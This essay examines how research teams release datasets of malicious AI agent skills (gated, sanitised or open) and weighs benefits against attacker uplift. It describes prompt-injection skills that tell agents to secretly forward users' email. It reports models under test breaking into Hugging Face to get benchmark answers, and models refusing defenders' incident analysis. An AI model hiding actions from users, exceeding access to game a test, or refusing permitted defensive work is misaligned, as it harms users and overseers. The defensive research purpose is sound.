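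Publishing a sample from a less dangerous category, such as defamation, would still be risky because the same jailbreak technique can work for every category. The requests alone would probably do little harm, but someone could reuse the template from a defamation prompt to ask about weapons.

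## How do gated releases of malicious data work, and do they hold?

A gate lets a research team share working attacks with some people without publishing them. MLCommons' controlled review of its jailbreaks is one example, but gates range from a request form that nobody reviews to a test in which the data never leaves its owner's computers. Malicious agent skills are useful for comparing gates because several teams collected similar skills in 2026 and released them on very different terms.

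### Four kinds of gate

The lightest gate is a click-through page, such as Hugging Face's default form for gated datasets. Nobody checks who the user is or what they want the data for. The owner receives the name of each user who accepts the terms, which may deter some casual misuse, but an attacker can give a false name.

Some authors review each access request themselves, as Liu and colleagues do for the full samples of their 157 malicious skills. Applicants must say who they are and what they plan to do. The authors know the material well, but they may be unable to check much beyond an email address, and applicants can lie about their plans.

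A vetted programme gives the members it admits access to a whole collection. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization shares its threat data this way. It checks who applicants are more than what they will do with any particular file. An expelled member would lose the whole collection, so the threat of expulsion may deter a breach better than the threat of losing one dataset.

In a hosted test, the owner keeps the data and runs other people's systems on it, as MLCommons does with the private prompts in its official safety test. For malicious skills, a developer would submit a detector, and the owner would run it and return only the scores. The owner would need to check the detector first, because a dishonest developer could design it to copy the skills into its output.

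| Gate | Who checks | What they check | What a breach could cost the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click-through page | Nobody, by default | Only that the user accepted the terms | Future access, if the owner notices |
| Request to the authors | The dataset's authors | Identity, affiliation and intended use | Future access, and perhaps a complaint to an employer or university |
| Vetted programme | The programme's staff | Whether the applicant belongs to an eligible group | Membership, and with it the whole collection |
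| Hosted test | The test's owner | The submitted system | The score, and the right to enter again |

The last column lists penalties that an owner can impose, whether or not the terms mention them. Liu and colleagues name no penalty. Under every arrangement except the hosted test, the user gets a copy, and an owner who discovers a breach can't delete that copy.

Hosted tests are awkward for skill detectors because many detectors depend on a language model that runs elsewhere. Of the six detectors in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, four can use a language model. The marketplace skills.sh relies on three other detectors that work only as remote services. To test those three, the owner would have to send the skills to the companies that run them. To keep the skills in-house, the owner could test only detectors that run locally, and would have to supply any language model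 they needed.

The same problem affects anyone who has promised not to redistribute gated samples. A detector that calls a commercial model sends the text of each skill to the model's provider. Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 this way to search for malicious instructions, though the skills were public at the time. A user bound by their terms would need to know whether sending a sample to OpenAI counts as redistribution.

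### How Liu and colleagues found and released the 157 skills

Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. Both mainly index packages that developers keep in public code repositories, and neither vetted what it listed. The team narrowed the collection in three steps:

1. A program searched every skill's instructions and scripts for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that reads passwords or runs a script from the internet. GPT-5.2 also read the instructions, because attackers can word a malicious instruction in too many ways for fixed patterns to catch. This left 4,287 candidates, or 4.4% of the collection.
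2. The team ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys planted inside. Each container had a 60-second time limit. In this step, 762 candidates did something suspicious, such as sending a fake key to an outside server.
3. Two researchers independently reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious. Most of the other 605 were harmless tools with a good reason to handle sensitive material, such as password managers.

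The 157 skills contained 632 malicious features, an average of about four each. Of these, 84% were in the main instruction file and only 8.5% were in program code. One email skill, for example, included instructions for the agent to copy every message to the attacker and not mention it to the user.

Of the 157 skills, 110 ran code from elsewhere without trying to override the agent's instructions, and they were usually built to steal data. Another 16 tried to take control of the agent without running code from elsewhere.

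The total of 157 is probably too low, but it is hard to say by how much. The team sampled 413 of the 4,130 candidates it had not confirmed and classed 93.2% of the sample as malware that had stayed dormant during the short test. If that rate held for all the unconfirmed candidates, about 3,850 more would be malicious, and the study would have confirmed only about 4% of the malicious skills among its candidates. This is difficult to reconcile with the third step, where the reviewers judged most of the 605 rejected skills to be harmless tools. Those 605 make up about 15% of the unconfirmed candidates, but only 4.9% of the sample were legitimate security tools.

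Liu and colleagues reported all 157 skills before publishing. The registries had removed 147 by the time the team submitted its paper, and they have since removed or de-indexed the rest. A de-indexed skill no longer appears in the registry's listings, but its package may still be in the original repository, so the team withholds the repository addresses.

The paper treats the complete removal as independent confirmation that the labels were right. *Demystifying Detectors* casts doubt on this. Its later review confirmed only 95 of the skills as malicious, judged 34 harmless, and found the other 28 either risky without bad intent or too ambiguous to classify. The two teams used different definitions, so the later review is not necessarily right about every skill. But if even some of the 34 were harmless, the registries removed harmless skills, perhaps because taking down a reported skill is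 easier than investigating it.

Besides the labels and analysis scripts, anyone can download the software that found the skills. The paper leaves out working attack code, live server addresses and the publishers' names. To get the full samples, an applicant must:

- give an institutional affiliation and a verifiable academic or security-industry email address
- briefly describe the intended research
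- promise not to redistribute the samples
- acknowledge the current remediation status of the dataset, meaning how far the registries have dealt with the skills

The authors review each request and send approved applicants a time-limited link to a restricted archive. The time limit stops a forwarded link from working later but has no effect on files already downloaded. Only the affiliation and email address are easy to check in advance. The promise not to redistribute depends on the applicant's honesty, and the acknowledgement mainly ensures the applicant knows that some copies may still be in circulation.

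The dataset's labels are publicly available but the full skills are not, although the abstract describes the dataset as public. According to the paper, the team did not want to create a channel for distributing malware.

### How other teams released similar skills

*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, the live marketplace study, openly released its labelled dataset of more than 200 skills, both malicious and harmless. The dataset records each malicious skill's attack type and marks the passages that contain the attack.

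The team argued in its defence that the skills were already public. Liu and colleagues similarly argued that attackers were already using these techniques, so publishing the study would add no new offensive capability, but they still gated access to the samples. The two teams therefore agreed that the attacks were not new, but disagreed about whether a convenient collection of them could do harm.

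There is a good case that the marketplace study's collection saves attackers little searching. The language model calls for the study's scan of 134,934 skills cost about $34, and 49 of the 131 confirmed malicious skills made their purpose obvious. Someone who wanted examples could find some without the dataset, though sorting real attacks from false alarms would take more work. But the other 82 skills were disguised as ordinary tools, and existing scanners missed most of them. A labelled set of attacks that get past scanners is more useful to an attacker than a random set of malicious skills.

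The team reported every confirmed malicious skill to the marketplaces before publication, but its paper doesn't say whether the marketplaces removed any. If they did, the argument that the skills were already public became weaker just as the dataset came out.

In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang and colleagues sanitised only the five malicious skills that contained sensitive credentials. This protects the people or services the credentials belong to, but does little to stop anyone using the attacks.

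Koc and colleagues describe *ClawHub Security Signals* as a sanitised dataset. They redacted passwords and keys and removed private identifiers, but they describe no step that disarms malicious code or instructions. Of the dataset's 67,453 entries, 13,255 include files from the skill's package besides the instruction file, and 6,785 of those entries include program code.

The dataset includes some skills that people have verified as malicious, but this version leaves out the human labels. This makes the verified attacks harder to pick out, though the ClawHub registry's automated verdicts already narrow the search to 206 skills. The OpenClaw Foundation, whose staff helped produce the dataset, is also behind ClawHub. If ClawHub removes a malicious skill from its website but leaves it in the dataset, people can still get a copy.

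Wang and colleagues recorded the terms of the 13 sources they used. The permissive software licences MIT and Apache 2.0 let people copy and republish the material. CC BY 4.0 allows the same if they give credit, and CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 also bans commercial use and requires people to share adaptations on the same terms.

| Dataset | Public version | Recorded licence | Wang and colleagues' policy on republishing full packages |
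|---|---|---|---|
| MalSkillBench | 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills | Academic research only | Directions for obtaining them |
| The 157 skills | Labels and metadata | MIT | Main text only |
| Skill-Inject | 319 pairs of an attack and a task | MIT | Allowed |
| SkillLeakBench | Labels and metadata for 520 skills | MIT | Main text only |
| Agent Skill Malware | 347 skills, 124 of them malicious | MIT | Allowed |
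| AgentTrap | 141 skills, 91 of them malicious | None stated | Metadata and hashes |
| ClawHub Security Signals | 67,453 skills with secrets redacted | MIT | Allowed |
| SkillTrojan | 3 example skills | Apache 2.0 | Allowed |
| SkillHarm | 879 malicious skills | CC BY 4.0 | Metadata and hashes |
| SkillTrustBench | 5,520 skills, 2,863 of them malicious | CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 | Metadata and hashes |
| ATR Skill Security Benchmark | 498 skills, 32 of them malicious | MIT | Allowed |
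| SkillFortifyBench | 540 test items, including 90 malicious skills | MIT | Allowed |
| SkillSafetyBench | 155 attack cases | Apache 2.0 | Allowed |

You can't infer much from a dataset's licence about how dangerous its creators thought it was. The 157 skills and ClawHub Security Signals have the same licence, but one team gated its samples and the other let anyone download its skills from Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues also withhold full packages from SkillHarm, although its licence allows republication, so the reason is more likely their own safety policy.

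SkillTrojan reports a dataset of more than 3,000 skills with hidden malicious behaviour, but Wang and colleagues found only three examples in its official repository, one of them malicious. The repository offers no way to request the rest.

### What happened to the gated skills

MaliciousSkillBench has made public the exact main text of 153 of the 157 gated skills. This did not break the terms of access. Wang and colleagues worked from copies that the original authors provided, and four people co-wrote both papers. The team that restricted access to the skills was free to decide later that the text did not need protection.

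The change still weakened the gate considerably. The main instruction file held 84% of the malicious features that Liu and colleagues had counted, so the public text probably contains most of the harmful content. The gate still covers the scripts and other files in each package, so it may protect against a skill whose attack is in a separate script. It probably offers little protection against a skill whose main file tells the agent to do something harmful.

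Registries have now removed or de-indexed all the skills, which protects only people who might have installed one by accident. Removal also makes the skills harder for an attacker to find elsewhere, which is a reason to keep the text gated rather than release it.

SkillLeakBench changed in a similar way. Its public version had labels and metadata but no malicious skills, and MaliciousSkillBench added the text of 33 from copies the authors had supplied. Wang and colleagues say that if they correct the benchmark, they will release a new version and keep the old one available. This helps others reproduce results, but any mistake in the old version would stay public even after it was corrected.

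MaliciousSkillBench also includes text from datasets whose full packages it does not republish. Four of these, MalSkillBench, AgentTrap, SkillHarm and SkillTrustBench, account for at least nine in ten of its malicious skills. MalSkillBench is licensed only for academic research, yet anyone can read its text in MaliciousSkillBench. This may not breach the licence, since Wang and colleagues are using the text for research, but someone who downloads the combined dataset may never see MalSkillBench's terms.

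*Demystifying Detectors* adds two more cases of skills passing between teams. Its team got the full packages of the 157 skills directly from the people who had collected them, which shows that the gate did let outside researchers in. For an additional test, they took 154 SkillSafetyBench packages from another team's collection. This doesn't appear to have broken any terms, since the original licence, Apache 2.0, allows redistribution.

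The paper probably credits the wrong collection, though. It says the packages came from the "SRC013 collection" in MalSkillBench, but SRC013 is the label that the similarly named MaliciousSkillBench uses for SkillSafetyBench. MaliciousSkillBench also kept exactly 154 of the original 155 cases. Such a mistake is harmless when the original licence is permissive, but with gated data it could leave a later user unable to tell whose terms apply or whom to ask for permission.

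A gate can't control copies that another team collected independently. After removing duplicates within each source, Wang and colleagues counted 7,741 malicious skills from 11 sources, but only 7,539 were distinct across sources. The overlap may come from teams independently collecting the same skills from the same marketplaces. If one team gates a skill and another publishes it, an attacker can get it from the second team.

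Someone refused access to the 157 skills could also use Liu and colleagues' public software to look for new ones. The full process took about 72 hours on a large server, and a later check in 2026 found 12.6 times as many skills in the registries as in January. To label skills accurately, a user would still have to run the suspicious ones safely and review the results, but an attacker who only wants ideas may not need accurate labels.

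To catch unauthorised re-uploads, an owner could search public sites for the hashes of gated files, though changing a single character in a file would defeat this. The owner could also give each approved user a slightly different copy, so that a leaked file could be traced to the person who received it. The differences would have to be too small to affect the research, and two users who compared their copies could find and remove them.

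### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

A gate can also fail if someone breaks into the computers that hold the data. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while looking for solutions to the ExploitGym benchmark.

OpenAI confirmed that its models had obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's production database, in a statement quoted in Willison's *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, confirmed unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. The company reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and was still checking whether customer data had been affected. It published much more about the attack on 27 July, as Willison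 notes, so the 16 July notice may not cover everything that was taken.

These findings show that even a dataset owner who carefully reviews every applicant depends on the security of the site that stores the files, though they don't show that anyone took gated malware or malicious skills. A large host may have better security than a university team could manage alone, but a break-in there could expose many gated datasets at once. An owner can reduce that risk by encrypting the most dangerous files before uploading them and sending the key separately to approved users.

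### Who gets access

The break-in is also an example of safeguards hindering defenders. Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's Opus and Fable models to start analysing the attack, but Fortune reports that they refused much of the work. According to Willison, the safeguards could not distinguish between an attacker and someone responding to an attack. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model from Z.ai that it could run itself.

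Those safeguards controlled what a model would do, but a gate on data can lead to the same mistake. A human reviewer can ask questions and make exceptions, which an automatic filter may not do. But human review is usually slower, and a defender responding to an attack may need a sample within hours.

Liu and colleagues' first condition favours people at universities and security companies. Their ethics section lists small developers and organisations without security teams among those most exposed to malicious skills. These groups are also the least likely to have an academic or security-industry email address. They can use the public labels and scripts, but to test their own defences on the full samples, they may need someone with the right affiliation to apply for them.

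Independent developers can also make good detectors. *Demystifying Detectors* included two that no marketplace uses, because earlier benchmarks had ranked them above the ones marketplaces use. One of them, skill-vetter, is by a developer who publishes as spclaudehome. Such a developer might have an affiliation that qualifies them for access, but would have to give up anonymity to prove it.

An affiliation proves little about what someone will do with the data. A university may give email addresses to thousands of students, and an attacker who takes over one of their accounts would pass the affiliation check. Requiring an affiliation may be most useful after the data is shared, because it gives the dataset's authors an institution to contact if they discover a leak.

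Liu and colleagues don't report how many people have applied for the samples, how long approval takes or how many applicants they have refused. Without these numbers, readers can't tell whether the gate mostly stops attackers or inconveniences researchers, or whether it lets nearly everyone through. The team could publish yearly totals, the reasons for refusals and the types of institution applicants come from, without naming anyone. Even then, a low refusal rate would be hard to interpret, because it could mean the reviewers are too lenient or the conditions had already discouraged people from applying.

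## How can a research team decide what to release?

The law, the conference where a team hopes to publish and the site that hosts its files each limit its choice between open, sanitised and gated release of working attacks. Within those limits, the team has to weigh a release's benefit to defenders against its benefit to attackers.

### Conference rules

USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, requires every 2027 submission to include an appendix that tells reviewers where to find the data and code or explains why the authors can't provide them (USENIX, *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers*, 2026). The call lists "adversarial risk" among the acceptable reasons for keeping material from the public, but still asks authors to show that material to reviewers in confidence if they can. Before the conference finally accepts a paper, its authors must publish any submitted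 material that can be public, and a separate committee checks that they have.

USENIX's 2026 rules made it harder for teams to withhold attacks. Authors could hold back a method to prevent misuse "before defenses are deployed", which is a better argument for delay than for permanent secrecy. If their explanation didn't convince reviewers, they had to share the material or have their paper rejected. They could restrict access to sensitive files on Zenodo, a research archive, but had to publish everything else. Authors who restricted files that were not sensitive would lose their place at the conference.

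USENIX required every paper in 2026 to include an appendix on ethical considerations, but for 2027 the appendix is only "strongly encouraged". Reviewers still assess the ethics of each paper and can reject it on those grounds. A team can therefore face objections for withholding too much or releasing too much, but only withholding automatically requires a written explanation.

The openness rules seem to have had a large effect. *USENIX Security*, a table of past conferences, lists 142 sets of research material for 2024 and 394 for 2025, the first year of the open-science policy. Some of the increase may reflect a larger conference or better record-keeping. In 2026, IEEE S&P, another major security conference, "strongly encouraged" authors to submit their material for checking but did not require it.

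Machine-learning conferences rely more on disclosure by authors. NeurIPS, one of the largest, rejects papers without review if they omit its checklist, which includes a question about safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. But under the instructions reproduced in *Mutual Information Based Re-Trainability Preservation for Pruning and Feature Selection* (2024), answering "no" to a question was generally not grounds for rejection, so a team had to address the question about safeguards but did not necessarily need to have any.

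NeurIPS (2026) now also requires datasets to come with machine-readable information about how their creators made them, their limitations and their intended use. This could warn a careful user that a file contains live attacks, but it won't stop a malicious user. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers on language technology, gives more practical suggestions. Its checklist mentions gated release and publishing defences alongside attacks as ways to reduce risk.

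### Hosting sites and the law

The choice of host affects how easily a team can undo a release. In 2026, USENIX did not accept GitHub or personal websites as final hosts because it wanted permanent archives. A permanent archive helps other researchers repeat a study, but it makes it harder to withdraw material that the team later regrets releasing. GitHub, which rewrote its rules after the 2021 dispute over Microsoft Exchange exploits, allows attack code for research but not in support of an attack under way.

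Some countries criminalise supplying attack tools. Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a program or data intending it to be used in a computer crime, or believing that it is likely to be. A research team would seldom intend a crime, but if its own paper predicted misuse, it might find it harder to deny believing that misuse was likely. Under their guidance, prosecutors consider, among other things, whether the material is widely used for legitimate purposes.

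Section 202c of the German Criminal Code makes it an offence to prepare certain computer crimes by making or distributing programs designed to commit them. In 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court said that a dual-use tool is not covered merely because a criminal could use it. Malware written for crime meets the design requirement, but security professionals who handle it for testing lack the criminal intent that the offence also requires. The court still saw a legal risk in their passing it to people they cannot assume are trustworthy. A German team therefore has a reason to vet people before giving them access rather than allow anonymous downloads.

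Export rules can complicate sharing a restricted dataset with people from other countries. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) explains that a 2013 change to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, and a 2021 EU regulation both treat intrusion software as a controlled dual-use item. Critics say these controls hinder ordinary security work, such as sharing details of a flaw across borders.

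### What the decision should compare

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. One of his categories, the attention hazard, is especially relevant to attack datasets. Pointing people to dangerous information can increase the risk even if the information is already public. A dataset that picks 200 malicious skills out of a marketplace of 100,000 draws attention to them, so the fact that they were already public does not fully justify releasing it.

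Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe considered in 2020 whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. They said the answer depends on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, how well each side can use it, and whether a fix exists and can spread. They warned AI researchers against assuming that publication favours defence just because it often does with software flaws. Jailbreaks of open-weight models, for example, have no fix that can spread.

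These questions suggest a simple comparison. For each form of release, a team can estimate:

net value = benefit − (extra attacks × harm per attack) − cost of the gate

The benefit covers better defences and results that others can check. "Extra attacks" means the number of successful attacks that would not have happened without the release. There is too little evidence to estimate this number, so a team should try several values and see whether its decision changes.

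### An invented example

Suppose a team has 200 malicious agent skills, 20 of which people can still install from a registry. Liu and colleagues were in a similar position when they submitted their paper. The numbers below are invented. Each successful attack does $10,000 of harm. Publishing the findings without any skills is the baseline and counts as zero.

| | Full release | Gated release | Sanitised release |
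|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | $100,000 | $80,000 | $50,000 |
| Cost of the gate | $0 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Extra attacks, as a share of those under full release | 100% | 20% | 5% |

Sanitising the dataset halves the benefit because it removes text that detectors need. Restricting access to approved applicants still allows a fifth of the attacks because some applicants lie and some files leak. The results depend heavily on how many extra attacks full release would cause.

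| Extra attacks under full release | Full | Gated | Sanitised | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90,000 | $68,000 | $49,500 | Full |
| 5 | $50,000 | $60,000 | $47,500 | Gated |
| 20 | −$100,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 | Sanitised |
| 120 | −$1,100,000 | −$170,000 | −$10,000 | Findings only |

In the example, full release is best if the team expects fewer than 3.75 extra attacks, gated release is best from there to about 13, and sanitised release is best from about 13 to 100. Above 100, publishing only the findings is best. Two researchers who agree on everything else could still recommend different releases if one expects three extra attacks and the other expects five.

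Multiplying every dollar value by ten would leave the ranking unchanged, so the team has to judge how many attacks the benefit is worth. In this example, the benefit of full release is worth ten attacks. That is still hard to judge, but easier than putting a price on a dataset.

Gated release can be the best choice only if the gate allows no more than about 43% of the extra attacks. With a weaker gate, full release is better at low uplift and sanitised release is better at high uplift. A gate could easily become this weak without its owner noticing, for example if another dataset published most of the same text, as *MaliciousSkillBench* did with the 157 skills.

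### The 20 skills that people can still install

The comparison so far treats all the skills in the dataset alike, but the 20 live ones may carry most of the risk. The registry hasn't removed them, which suggests that they get past its current checks, and that is useful for an attacker to know. A reader could also install one by mistake. But anyone can already download these 20, whereas the dataset may be the easiest source of the 180 that the registry has deleted.

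Suppose the team expects eight extra attacks from full release, six of them from the live skills. If it has to release all 200 skills the same way, gated release is the best option at $54,000, followed by sanitised release at $46,000 and full release at $20,000. But it could publish the 180 deleted skills in full and hold back the other 20. If the benefit is proportional to the number of skills published, this is worth $70,000, more than any of the other three options.

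Once the registry deletes the remaining 20 skills, the team can publish them too. If they then carry the same risk as the other deleted skills, this adds nearly $8,000. The plan would be worse than gating everything only if the 20 live skills provided more than about a quarter of the dataset's benefit, which might be true if they were the only examples of a new kind of attack.

Dividing a dataset this way is probably more useful than arguing about each number's exact value. The team needs only a rough idea of which records are riskiest, and it can check which skills are still in the registry on the day of release. A team could similarly separate exploits for unpatched flaws, or jailbreaks that still work, from the rest of a dataset.

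### When the average misleads

An average can hide a small chance of an enormous loss. In the earlier case of one extra attack, full release wins by $22,000. If full release also carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of enabling an attack that costs $1 billion, its value falls from $90,000 to −$10,000. Assuming gating cuts that chance to a fifth and sanitising cuts it to a twentieth, gated release becomes the best choice at $48,000. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, full release still wins, at $80,000 against $66,000 for gated release.

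Nobody can tell from the available evidence which of those two probabilities is more accurate. Even if 100 similar releases had passed without a catastrophe, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance per release was below about 3%, which is 300 times the higher of the two guesses. A team that chose full release would almost certainly see nothing go wrong, and could conclude that it had judged the risk well when it had only been lucky.

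For the most dangerous material, a team should ask how bad the worst realistic outcome is before it calculates an average. MLCommons took this approach with its jailbreaks, and Maple and colleagues also recommend considering how easily an attack transfers, scales and can be patched. Because someone can imagine a disaster for almost any dataset, the team should exclude most of these scenarios as unrealistic and explain which steps lead from its files to the harm. Skills that steal passwords usually cause serious but limited losses, whereas the harm from a working procedure to grow a pathogen may not be limited.

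A team can't undo a release, so it has a reason to start with gated access even if it expects to open the data later. Suppose full release would cause either one extra attack or 20, with equal probability, and the team will know which within a year. Releasing everything today would lose $5,000 on average, while keeping access gated permanently would be worth $49,000. Starting with gated access and releasing everything only if the lower estimate proves right would be worth about $55,000, ignoring what the public loses while it waits.

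Waiting is useful only if the team learns something in the meantime. It could check whether registries have deleted the malicious skills and scanners now catch them, or test whether an open-weight model can already write equivalent ones. The team is unlikely to learn much by looking for attacks that used its data, because these are hard to trace.

### Giving defenders a head start

The comparison above also leaves out the order in which people receive the data. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) analyses this issue for AI models rather than datasets, using a game between an AI company, a defender and an attacker. The company decides how long the defender can use a new model before the attacker gets it. The defender has to find a flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit,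 or work one out from the patch.

Each round of the game represents a week, and a more capable model makes each step more likely to succeed. If a step has probability *p* of succeeding in a week, it takes 1/*p* weeks on average. By Landolt and colleagues' estimates for Claude Mythos Preview, an attacker needs about seven weeks to find a flaw and build an exploit, and a defender with the same model needs about ten weeks to ship a patch. An attacker with only the older Claude Opus 4.6 needs almost 12 weeks, so a defender with Mythos Preview usually ships the patch first.

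Giving both sides a better model at the same time barely helps the defender. As the shared model improves from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks in the game rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's overall losses hardly change. Giving the defender Mythos Preview 24 weeks early brings the frequency back to 0.27. When the researchers varied their estimates, some head start was the best policy in 80% to 95% of simulations.

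The 24-week head start should not be taken as a recommendation. The probabilities came from GPT-5.1, which played five security experts drawing on benchmark results. Landolt and colleagues also had to choose the penalty for delay, and a higher penalty shortens the best head start. The best head start is 12 weeks when the game has one flaw instead of two.

The game applies only partly to datasets. A company can give defenders early access to a model without handing over the model, but a team that shares a dataset usually hands over the files. Landolt and colleagues assume that attackers get nothing until the head start ends, which is optimistic for files that several organisations have downloaded. A dataset also helps defenders only if they can act on it. Registries can delete malicious skills and scanner developers can write new rules within weeks, but nobody can use a collection of prompt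 injections to patch the underlying weakness in language models.

Where defenders can act, giving them a head start has little downside. In the invented example, suppose the team sends the skills to registries and scanner developers first, and that this halves the extra attacks under every form of release. Gating then overtakes full release at 7.5 of the attacks originally expected, instead of 3.75. The team loses a few weeks, but full release, with all its scientific value, remains the better choice in more cases.

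In an earlier economic model that Landolt and colleagues discuss, disclosing software flaws makes people better off only if unknown flaws are easy enough to find that attackers would strike anyway, and enough users install the patch. AI is making flaws easier to find, which strengthens the case for publishing, but it doesn't make users install patches sooner.

### Who checks the team's judgement?

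Every number in such a comparison comes from people who want to publish. A popular dataset brings its authors citations and invitations, while any harm falls on strangers whom nobody is likely to connect to the release. These incentives can affect even an honest team's estimates. In the invented example, guessing three extra attacks instead of five would be enough to justify the most open option.

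*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* includes the research team's own assessment of whether to publish. The team argues that companies already sell the manipulation it studied, that defenders will gain more from the measurements than manipulators will, and that withholding the results would leave others unable to judge the problem. The reasoning is sensible, and the team's evidence of an existing market supports it. But nobody outside the team appears to have estimated how much the paper would help manipulators, and the same three arguments would fit many papers on attacks that criminals already use.

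In its 2026 guidelines, which it still recommends, USENIX tells authors to ask how someone who was not involved would judge the work, rather than pick the decision they want and then look for an ethical argument to support it. They also can't justify a decision by pointing to an earlier paper that did the same thing, since better technology may have changed the balance of benefit and harm. Approval from a university's ethics board is not enough either, because USENIX does not expect such boards to understand computer security. USENIX also says the right choice is sometimes not to publish.

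*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for outside review. It mainly addresses papers that declare an advanced model safe enough without releasing the evidence. Under the proposal, authors would publish the evidence if that was safe. Otherwise, a confidential panel would examine it and publish a statement on whether it was adequate. Authors who could not show the evidence even to the panel could still describe their findings, but could not use them to argue that a model was safe to release.

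The panel would have five to seven members from universities and government AI institutes, who would serve for three years. Anyone who had worked with the authors in the previous five years would have to step aside. The panel would log who opened the files. A trial would cover at most five papers a year. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that few people are qualified, that some have ties to the companies they would review, and that files could leak.

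Their plan would help with only part of the problem for attack datasets. It applies to any paper that evaluates whether AI can carry out cyberattacks on its own, so a benchmark such as ExploitGym would qualify, but a plain collection of malicious skills might not. The panel would mainly identify teams that withhold too much, because it would see files from teams that asked for confidential review and could tell them to publish. If a team had decided to publish everything, its paper would go only to ordinary reviewers, who might not have the expertise to recognise a dangerous release.

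A team can get some outside checking without a new panel. At its 2026 conference, USENIX let authors submit material that they could not make public, and volunteers tested in confidence whether it worked and whether it reproduced the paper's results. USENIX expected this material to include exploits under embargo, and told the volunteers not to keep copies. This lets a team withhold its attacks without asking readers to take the results entirely on trust. The paper's reviewers had to judge separately whether withholding the material was the right decision.

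These conference checks can all come too late. USENIX allows authors to post their papers online during the months of review, and doing so doesn't stop them from posting the data as well. By the time a reviewer objects, people may have copied the files. A team that wants outside advice to affect the release has to get it before the first upload. It could give the riskiest records to a security researcher with no stake in the paper and ask for an estimate of the uplift before revealing its own.
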